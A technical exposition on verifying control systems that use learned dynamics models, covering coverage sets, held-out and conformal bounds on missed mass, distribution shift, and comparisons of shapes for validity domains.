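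Suppose the real system has a term 0.25(u² − x²)² that the model lacks. On both bands, this term is at most 0.0484, so an engineer who checks the model against every recorded pair will find that the bound of 0.05 holds. At the pair (0.9, −0.45), however, the term is 0.092, and the real system moves to 0.767 in the first step, outside the predicted set. The induction fails because its premise, that the bound holds on the whole rectangle, is false. The engineer has verified the bound only on the bands.

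### Between the steps

A discrete-time model predicts the state at the next control update, so J_k only needs to contain the state-action pairs at the updates. If the model predicts the state's rate of change, the tool also uses it at every moment between updates, and the test has to cover those moments too. Digital controllers usually hold each action constant until the next update, so the pair moves off the controller's graph as the state changes.

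For example, let the model be ẋ = 0.5u, where ẋ is the rate of change per second, and let the controller update once per second. Assume that the data support this model within log A's band. The controller π(x) = −x is in the middle of the band at every update. From x = 0.9, it holds the action at −0.9 while the state falls to 0.45, so x + u goes from 0 to −0.45 and the pair (x, u) leaves the band after 0.44 seconds. The controller π(x) = −0.8x starts closer to the edge, but its pair stays in the band throughout because x + u goes from 0.2x₀ to −0.2x₀, where x₀ is the state at the update.

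Kochdumper and colleagues (2022) handle held actions by treating the action as an additional state variable whose rate of change is zero. Their algorithm then computes joint sets of states and actions for time intervals as well as single moments, and the coverage test can use the interval sets directly. Shen and Chou's tool also encloses the motion during each interval, with the control input held constant.

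A simpler approach is to use a discrete-time model with several short steps per control update and test J at each step. All the short steps must then share the same symbol for the held action. In an example by Trapiello and colleagues, each short step flips the sign of the state and then adds the held action. The initial state and the action are both between −1 and 1. Over two steps the action cancels, so the state returns to its initial value, between −1 and 1. A tool that treats the two actions as independent gets a range from −3 to 3. Testing at short steps still leaves the times between them unchecked if the model gives the rate of change, but not if it predicts only from one short step to the next.

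In continuous time, the induction becomes an argument about the first moment the real system leaves C. The error bound holds up to that moment, so the real pair is in the computed joint set. If that set lies strictly inside C, the pair can't be at C's edge, so the system can't leave. The set must not touch the edge, because the bound might fail immediately beyond it. This margin isn't necessary in discrete time.

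### When C contains only part of J

A test often fails because only part of J_k lies outside C. Suppose a controller for the log A system uses π(x) = −0.5(x − 0.6) to move the state towards 0.6, while states of 0.5 or more are unsafe. The pairs (x, π(x)) lie in the band only for x between −1 and −0.2. From initial states between −0.6 and −0.4, the first test passes, and the next states are between −0.35 and −0.10. The second test fails because the pairs with x above −0.2 are outside the band.

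The simplest response is to reject the run at this point. The engineer can still report that the real state after one step is between −0.35 and −0.10, but can't claim anything about later steps.

Reporting which initial states pass is more informative. This is easy because the initial state and the later states share the symbol s₁. With x₀ = −0.5 + 0.1s₁, the state after one step is −0.225 + 0.075s₁ + 0.05t₁. If s₁ ≤ −1/3, so that x₀ is between −0.6 and about −0.533, this state is at most −0.2 for every possible model error t₁. This third of the initial set therefore passes the second test, and its state after two steps is between −0.1625 and 0.05. Kochdumper and colleagues (2019) use the same idea to find initial states guaranteed to satisfy a safety constraint. For n state variables, the time to extract such a subset grows like n², compared with n⁵ for repeating the reachability computation.

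The engineer can also work backwards from the uncovered states. The hybrid-zonotope method of Zhang, Zhang and Xu computes exactly which initial states reach a given region when the dynamics are linear and the controller is a ReLU network. For nonlinear dynamics, their *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (2023) computes a larger set that contains all such states, so any initial state outside it cannot reach the uncovered region. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) instead finds states that are guaranteed to lead to a target, so the engineer would choose the covered states as the target. All these calculations have to include the model error as a disturbance.

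A third response is to cut the reachable set to C and continue with the rest. This takes very little computation. In the formulas of Robbins and colleagues, intersecting a hybrid zonotope with a half-space adds only one continuous coefficient and one equation. They use such sets for planning, where discarding trajectories is harmless because the planner can choose one of those that remain, but verification has to account for every trajectory, including those that leave C.

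In the example, cutting the set after one step leaves the states between −0.35 and −0.20. The next set is the same interval as before, from −0.1625 to 0.05, but the tool now reports it for all the initial states instead of only a third of them. None of its pairs are in the band, so the next cut leaves an empty set. An empty set never overlaps the unsafe region, so the tool reports that the system is safe. But even if the model is exact everywhere, the system enters the unsafe region by the ninth step from every initial state.

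Cutting can describe a real system only if something prevents that system from leaving C. For example, a supervisor could replace any action above −x + 0.2 with −x + 0.2, which keeps every pair in the band. But this creates a new closed loop, so the tool has to compute the reachable sets again from the start. After two steps the state can be as high as 0.10, while the cut set ended at 0.05, because the supervisor changes what happens to the states above −0.2 instead of removing them. With the supervisor, the state never exceeds 0.3, so the system is safe but never reaches its target of 0.6.

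If the supervisor stops the machine instead, cutting correctly describes the runs that continue. The safety check must still use the uncut sets, because the machine may stop at a state that the cut removed. The engineer must also show that the machine can stop in time, without relying on the learned model if stopping takes the machine outside C.

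## Measuring a coverage set and choosing between representations

Before running the step-by-step check, an engineer needs two measurements: the share of new samples that fall outside C, to tell whether C is too small, and the amount of empty space inside C, to tell whether it is too large.

### Held-out samples

Suppose C leaves out a share η of the distribution that produced the log. This share is called the missed mass. The probability that N independent new samples all fall inside C is then (1 − η)^N. Setting this equal to a small probability δ gives

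η = 1 − δ^(1/N).

If none of N = 1,000 held-out samples falls outside C, the missed mass is below 0.46% with 99% confidence (δ = 0.01). This bound doesn't depend on the dimension or shape of C, but the samples must not have been used to build C. If a few samples do fall outside, the binomial distribution still gives a bound, which is about 1.0% for three out of 1,000.

Samples kept for testing can't help to build the set. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of dividing 3,000 samples from a Duffing oscillator between fitting and testing. Each bound on the missed mass could have at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of being wrong. An even split gave the lowest bound, 1.8%. With only ten samples for testing, the bound was 87.4% because ten were too few to support a tighter one. With only ten for fitting,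 it was 77.6% because the set was too small. Another method fits the set to all 3,000 samples and counts how many of them determine the result. It gave a bound of 3.5% and took 22 minutes, compared with about 15 seconds for the holdout method.

### Empty space inside the set

A test on held-out samples alone favors sets that are too large, as does the sample bound for Christoffel sets. *Data-driven Reachability using Christoffel Functions and Conformal Prediction* shows how much sets with the same guarantee can differ, using an example where the true set is four separate squares. Each method fitted a set to 8,000 samples and chose the threshold with 2,000 others, so every set had the same missed-mass limit of about 0.2%. But the sets wrongly included between 3.4% and 92.9% of the surrounding area outside the squares.

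There are several ways to measure the empty space:

- The dispersion is the b in the error bound Lb + e of Knuth and colleagues, but a single remote corner can determine it.
- The largest empty ball is the largest ball that fits inside C without containing a sample. It ignores narrow corners.
- The empty share is the fraction of C's volume that lies farther than a chosen r from every sample. It compares C with a fine union of balls of radius r.

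The table applies two of these to the pooled logs A and B, assuming enough samples to fill both bands.

| Candidate for C | Held-out pairs outside | Dispersion | Share of C more than 0.1 from any sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log A's band only | 45% | 0 | 0% |
| Both bands | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Rectangle | 0% | 0.71 | 49% |

We can't use the held-out samples to distinguish the rectangle from the two bands, or the empty space to distinguish one band from two. The largest empty ball in the rectangle has a radius of 0.41, which is smaller than the dispersion because the point farthest from the data, (0, 1.2), is on the rectangle's edge.

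The empty share is the easiest of the three to estimate in high dimensions. The engineer draws points uniformly at random from C and finds the distance from each to its nearest sample. With 1,000 points, the estimate is usually within three percentage points of the true share. The largest of these distances is only a lower bound on the dispersion, because the random points can miss the part of C farthest from any sample.

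The choice of r needs care because samples are far apart in high dimensions even where the log is dense. One option is to set r to the 95th percentile of the distances from held-out samples to their nearest training samples. If half of the random points in C are farther than r from every training sample, C contains much more empty space than the log's spacing explains.

A small missed mass can also leave a large gap in high dimensions. Dietrich and colleagues (2025) prove that a function with Lipschitz constant L can be at or below zero on all but a share η of a d-dimensional unit ball and still reach Lη^(1/d). If the function is the amount by which the model's error exceeds ε, and η is 0.46%, the error can exceed ε by up to 0.07L somewhere in the ball in two dimensions. In 14 dimensions the excess can reach 0.68L, because a ball with 0.46% of the unit ball's volume has 68% of its radius.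 Limiting the excess to γ using only samples and L takes about (L/γ)^d samples, which is 10¹⁴ for L/γ = 10 in 14 dimensions.

They conclude that such certainty is rarely worthwhile where a probabilistic guarantee is acceptable. However, the induction behind the step-by-step check requires the error bound to hold at every pair in J, so in high dimensions the engineer has to keep J close to the data or assume more about the system.

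### Samples from one trajectory

The formula for the missed mass assumes independent samples, but successive samples from one run are not independent. If a run leaves C, it usually stays outside for many samples, so the misses are clustered. Suppose 1,000 held-out samples come from 20 runs of 50 samples each, and none of them is outside C. Treating the samples as independent gives the limit of 0.46%. If only the runs are independent, each run counts once, and the data support only a limit of 21% on the share of runs that leave C at some point.

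A single long recording can be informative if the system's state soon stops depending much on its past. The mixing time t is roughly the number of steps this takes. *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) cites an earlier result that dependence lowers the guaranteed coverage by an amount of order (t/n)^(1/2) for n samples. In its own experiments, the loss appeared to be proportional to t/n. For t = 50 and n = 1,000, the two losses would be 0.22 and 0.05, up to constant factors. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, derive how much the observed coverage varies by chance under dependence. When the dependence is very strong, this variation may not follow a normal distribution, so the usual error bars would be wrong.

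Control logs often contain many separate runs, and it is simpler to treat each run as one sample. The engineer should then assign whole runs to fitting or testing.

### Setting a threshold by conformal calibration

Conformal calibration uses held-out data to choose the size of a set instead of measuring a finished one. It works for any set with an adjustable threshold, such as a sublevel set, an ellipsoid or a union of balls of equal radius. For runs of a control system, it goes as follows:

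1. Fit the function s to the training runs.
2. Give each calibration run a score, which is the largest value of s at any of its pairs. The run stays inside C exactly when its score is at most the threshold.
3. Sort the scores and use one of the largest as the threshold.

The choice of score depends on the guarantee needed. For 100 calibration runs and a target of 95%, the standard rule picks the fifth largest score. A new run then stays inside the coverage set with probability at least 95%, averaged over calibration sets. But an engineer has only one calibration set, and *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* calculates that coverage falls below 95% for 43.6% of calibration sets. Picking the second largest score reduces this to 3.7%. Guaranteeing 95% coverage with 95% confidence takes at least 59 calibration runs, regardless of their length.

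The calibration runs must be separate from the training runs. *Data-driven Reachability using Christoffel Functions and Conformal Prediction* objects that the sample bound of Devonport and colleagues uses the same samples to fit the polynomial and to set its threshold, so it calls their theorem a conjecture. With separate samples, the guarantee holds for any function s, even one fitted to data with outliers.

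Outliers among the calibration samples matter because a single false reading can set the threshold. If at most p of the samples are outliers, the engineer can use the (p + 1)th largest score as the threshold. With 1,000 calibration samples and up to 5% outliers, the confidence is 99.99% that the missed mass is below 10%, 84% that it is below 6%, and 3% that it is below 4%.

Conformal calibration can also raise the threshold, which enlarges C. If the calibrated set contains too much empty space, it is safer to keep a lower threshold and accept more false alarms.

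The target must not depend on how many calibration samples lie outside the set. Dietrich and colleagues (2026) compare such guarantees and correct for a target chosen after counting these samples. With 1,500 samples, the correction raises the limit from 2.26% to 2.80%. They generally prefer a plain held-out test, which leaves the set unchanged.

Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, fit a set by minimising its size plus a penalty for how far runs fall outside it. Raising the penalty enlarges the set until it contains nearly all the runs. In their tests on reachable sets, zonotopes were tighter than balls and ellipsoids but needed more runs for the same guarantee.

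### When the controller changes

These guarantees apply to the distribution that produced the log. A new controller produces different pairs, and *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* measures the effect on a linear system with five state variables. One method put a box around the recorded states at each step and calibrated its size. New runs under the old conditions stayed inside the boxes 97.7% of the time. This fell to 83.0% with a different feedback controller, and to 11.3% when the runs started at corners of the initial set and the actions stayed at their limits.

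For a coverage set, the containment test detects pairs outside C, so a drop like this is not dangerous in itself. An error bound that holds only for most recorded pairs is more dangerous. Suppose the states in log A are spread evenly and the model is badly wrong wherever x is above 0.991. This affects only 0.45% of the recorded pairs. But if the new task starts every run at x = 1, every run begins with a wrong prediction, even though its pairs can be well inside C.

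Several methods try to carry a guarantee over to a new controller:

- *Reweighting.* Calibration samples count for more if the new controller makes them more common. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the necessary quantities are hard to evaluate in high dimensions. For a controller without randomness, finite weights may not exist at all, because its pairs lie on a graph with zero volume.
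- *An added margin.* *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) treats a threshold as valid only for the policy that produced its data. For the next policy, it adds an offset that describes how far the scores could shift.
- *Calibration by region.* *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) assumes that a new policy changes how often each state occurs but not the distribution of the error at a given state. It calibrates each region separately, with a correction for shifts within the region.
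- *A limit on the shift.* Pantazis and Chong fit sets that still contain the runs after every run has moved by up to R. If turning the old distribution into the new one means moving runs by at most μ on average, the probability of leaving the set rises by at most μ/R.

The last bound is useful only for small changes. For single pairs, μ between log A and the controller −0.5x over the same states is at least 0.1, so keeping the added probability below 5% would require R to be at least 2, which is the entire range of the states.

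The shift can also continue after the engineer corrects for it. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) considers a robot among other agents that react to it. Making the controller more cautious changes how those agents behave, which changes the distribution used for calibration. The paper therefore looks for a safety margin that remains valid under the behaviour that the margin itself causes.

The containment test doesn't need this correction because it covers every pair the new controller can produce. However, its error bound must hold at all of those pairs, even those that were rare in the log.

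### Convex hull against support vector machine

Schweidtmann and colleagues compared a convex hull with a one-class support vector machine as validity domains on eight two-dimensional datasets. For each dataset, they trained a small neural network on a test function with several peaks and valleys. A global solver then found the lowest prediction inside each validity domain. They measured the error as the difference between the predicted and true values at that point.

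| Dataset | Persistent homology found | Error, hull | Error, support vector machine | Time, hull (s) | Time, support vector machine (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | Nothing | 8.52 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Two circles | Clusters | 3.65 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Box | Nothing | 2.14 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Box with hole | Hole | 1.65 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Circle with hole | Hole | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
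| Two ovals | Clusters | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Oval | Nothing | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Second box | Nothing | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.31 |

The hull fills in the banana's inward curve. The solver selected a point there where the predicted value was −5.2 but the true value was about 3.3. The hull was two to seven times as fast, but all the runs took less than a second.

Persistent homology detected both holes and both pairs of clusters, but it did not distinguish the banana from the oval or the boxes. Schweidtmann and colleagues conclude that the method can show that a hull is unsuitable but not that it is suitable. Their procedure, which uses the hull when persistent homology finds nothing, would have chosen the hull for the datasets with the largest and third-largest errors. Measuring the empty share would probably have flagged the banana, since the space inside its inward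 curve is far from any sample.

The plain box, by contrast, failed because its data included noisy outliers, which the hull has to contain. The support vector machine could leave out up to 3% of the samples, so part of its advantage comes from trimming the data rather than from a more flexible shape.

They also applied persistent homology to about 9,000 training samples from a sulphur recovery plant. Each sample had 20 inputs, made up of five measurements at four times. An exact calculation would have taken too long, so they approximated it. The result showed a separate cluster and several lasting holes, so they chose a support vector machine. The solver then found a control action in 0.33 seconds, but they had no physical model of the plant, so they could not test the controller in a closed loop.

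### Six validity domains

Shi and colleagues drew ten datasets from each of seven test functions with between 2 and 10 inputs. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network to each dataset, which gave 210 problems. The table compares the results with those of an optimiser restricted only to the range of each input. The gain is the share of that optimiser's gap to the true minimum that the additional restriction closed.

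| Validity domain | Gain in true outcome | Reduction in error | Problems with a better outcome | Problems with a worse outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 73.0% | 81.6% | 194 | 15 |
| One-class support vector machine | 62.1% | 75.2% | 172 | 38 |
| Distance to nearest sample | 58.2% | 62.5% | 173 | 30 |
| Covariance ellipsoid | 46.2% | 52.4% | 159 | 36 |
| Convex hull | 43.9% | 49.9% | 146 | 36 |
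| Principal components | 21.3% | 23.3% | 95 | 74 |

The last method keeps points close to a flat subspace through the data. With the settings in this study, it fixed one direction almost completely and limited the others only by each input's range, which may explain its weak result.

The support vector machine was by far the slowest. On a function with four inputs, most runs with the other domains took less than two seconds. With linear regression, the support vector machine took nearly the full hour allowed and proved its answer optimal in only two of ten problems. The solver of Schweidtmann and colleagues took less than a second, but with only two inputs.

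In another experiment, Shi and colleagues removed the samples around the true minimum, leaving a hole in the data. The forest again had the best outcome most often, in 14 of 21 combinations of function and model, compared with 13 before.

The ranking depends on the thresholds as well as the shapes, because each domain had its own threshold and these were not adjusted to give the same missed mass. The nearest-sample domain also used only the best tenth of the data, which steers the search towards good regions.

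In the four-squares example, the methods differed widely in how much area they included outside the squares, even with thresholds calibrated to the same missed mass. The isolation forest was the worst, including 92.9% of that area. The support vector machine included 65.7%, and a Christoffel polynomial of order 18 included 7.2%. The local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, was the best at 3.4%, but it handled outliers in the training data much worse than the polynomial did.

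A likely reason for the forest's reversal is that Shi and colleagues required a deep leaf in every tree, which can exclude many genuine samples. The calibrated version had to keep nearly all of these samples, and the threshold that did so also included most of the empty space.

### What carries over to containment tests

An error of 8.52 is not typical of the banana's hull, because an optimiser selects points where the error makes a prediction look better. A reachable set might never go near that point. Errors that make a prediction look worse also matter in a reachability check, but the optimiser does not select for them.

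The underlying weakness still applies. If J enters a notch that the hull fills, the containment test passes even though the error bound may be false in the notch. This is true whether or not an optimiser would have chosen a point there.

The running times don't carry over, because a containment test covers all of J, not just one point. The test can be harder than optimisation when the set is a hull in vertex form, and easier when it is an isolation forest.

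An optimiser is still useful for probing a coverage set, because it can find the pair in J that is farthest from its nearest sample. That distance measures empty space only where the closed loop goes, and the pair is a good place to collect more data.

### Choosing a representation

In the table, N is the number of samples and d is the dimension of the joint space. The usable dimensions are rough guides based on the counts and experiments in the earlier sections.

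| Representation | Building cost | Description size | Containment test | Holes and clusters | Usable dimension | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | One pass through the log | 2d numbers | 2d comparisons | No | Any | Ignores correlations |
| Convex hull | None for vertices, high for facets | N samples or the list of facets | Easy with facets, hard with vertices | Only with one hull per cluster | About 6 with facets | Fills notches, and rejects new samples in high dimensions |
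| Parallelotope | Low | d² + d numbers | Easy | No | Tens | Covers empty space if the data are skewed |
| General zonotope | Linear programme | d numbers per generator | Linear programme that can raise false alarms | No | Tens | Order reduction enlarges it |
| Ellipsoid | Low | d(d + 3)/2 numbers | Easy if J is an ellipsoid | No | Tens | Bulges beyond flat-sided data |
| Union of balls | Choosing the radius | N samples | Quick if one ball contains J, otherwise splitting | Yes | About 4, or more along narrow tubes | Radius too large or too small |
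| Union of boxes | Clustering | 2d numbers per box | Subtraction or mixed-integer search | Yes | About 4, or more along narrow tubes | Gaps and seams |
| Isolation forest | Low | Thousands of leaves | One linear programme per shallow leaf | Partly | Tested up to 10 | Empty space in deep leaves |
| Christoffel polynomial | One matrix inversion | Grows quickly with the order | Polynomial bounds | At higher orders | About 14 at order 2 | Loose at low orders, oscillates at high ones |
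| One-class support vector machine | Quadratic programme | The support vectors | Kernel bounds with splitting | Yes | Low, because of splitting | Wide kernels close gaps |

The engineer can narrow down the choice in this order:

1. *Dimension.* Up to about six dimensions, most of the shapes are practical. Above that, a parallelotope or an ellipsoid is usually the place to start. A union of small shapes is still possible if the closed loop stays near a few recorded manoeuvres.
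2. *Shape of the data.* Fit the simplest candidate and measure its empty share. If it is high, look for clusters and holes with persistent homology, and check for notches as well, since the method can miss them. Separate clusters can each have their own simple shape. Holes and notches need a union or a sublevel set.
3. *What the tool accepts.* If the tool produces zonotopes, a parallelotope or a polytope with known facets gives an exact and fast test. A tool that handles hybrid zonotopes can use a union of boxes directly. A sublevel set needs a tool that can bound a polynomial or kernel function over J.

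If no shape satisfies all three, covering the data with several parallelotopes is often a workable compromise. They should overlap where the data are continuous, so that the containment test doesn't fail at the boundaries between them.
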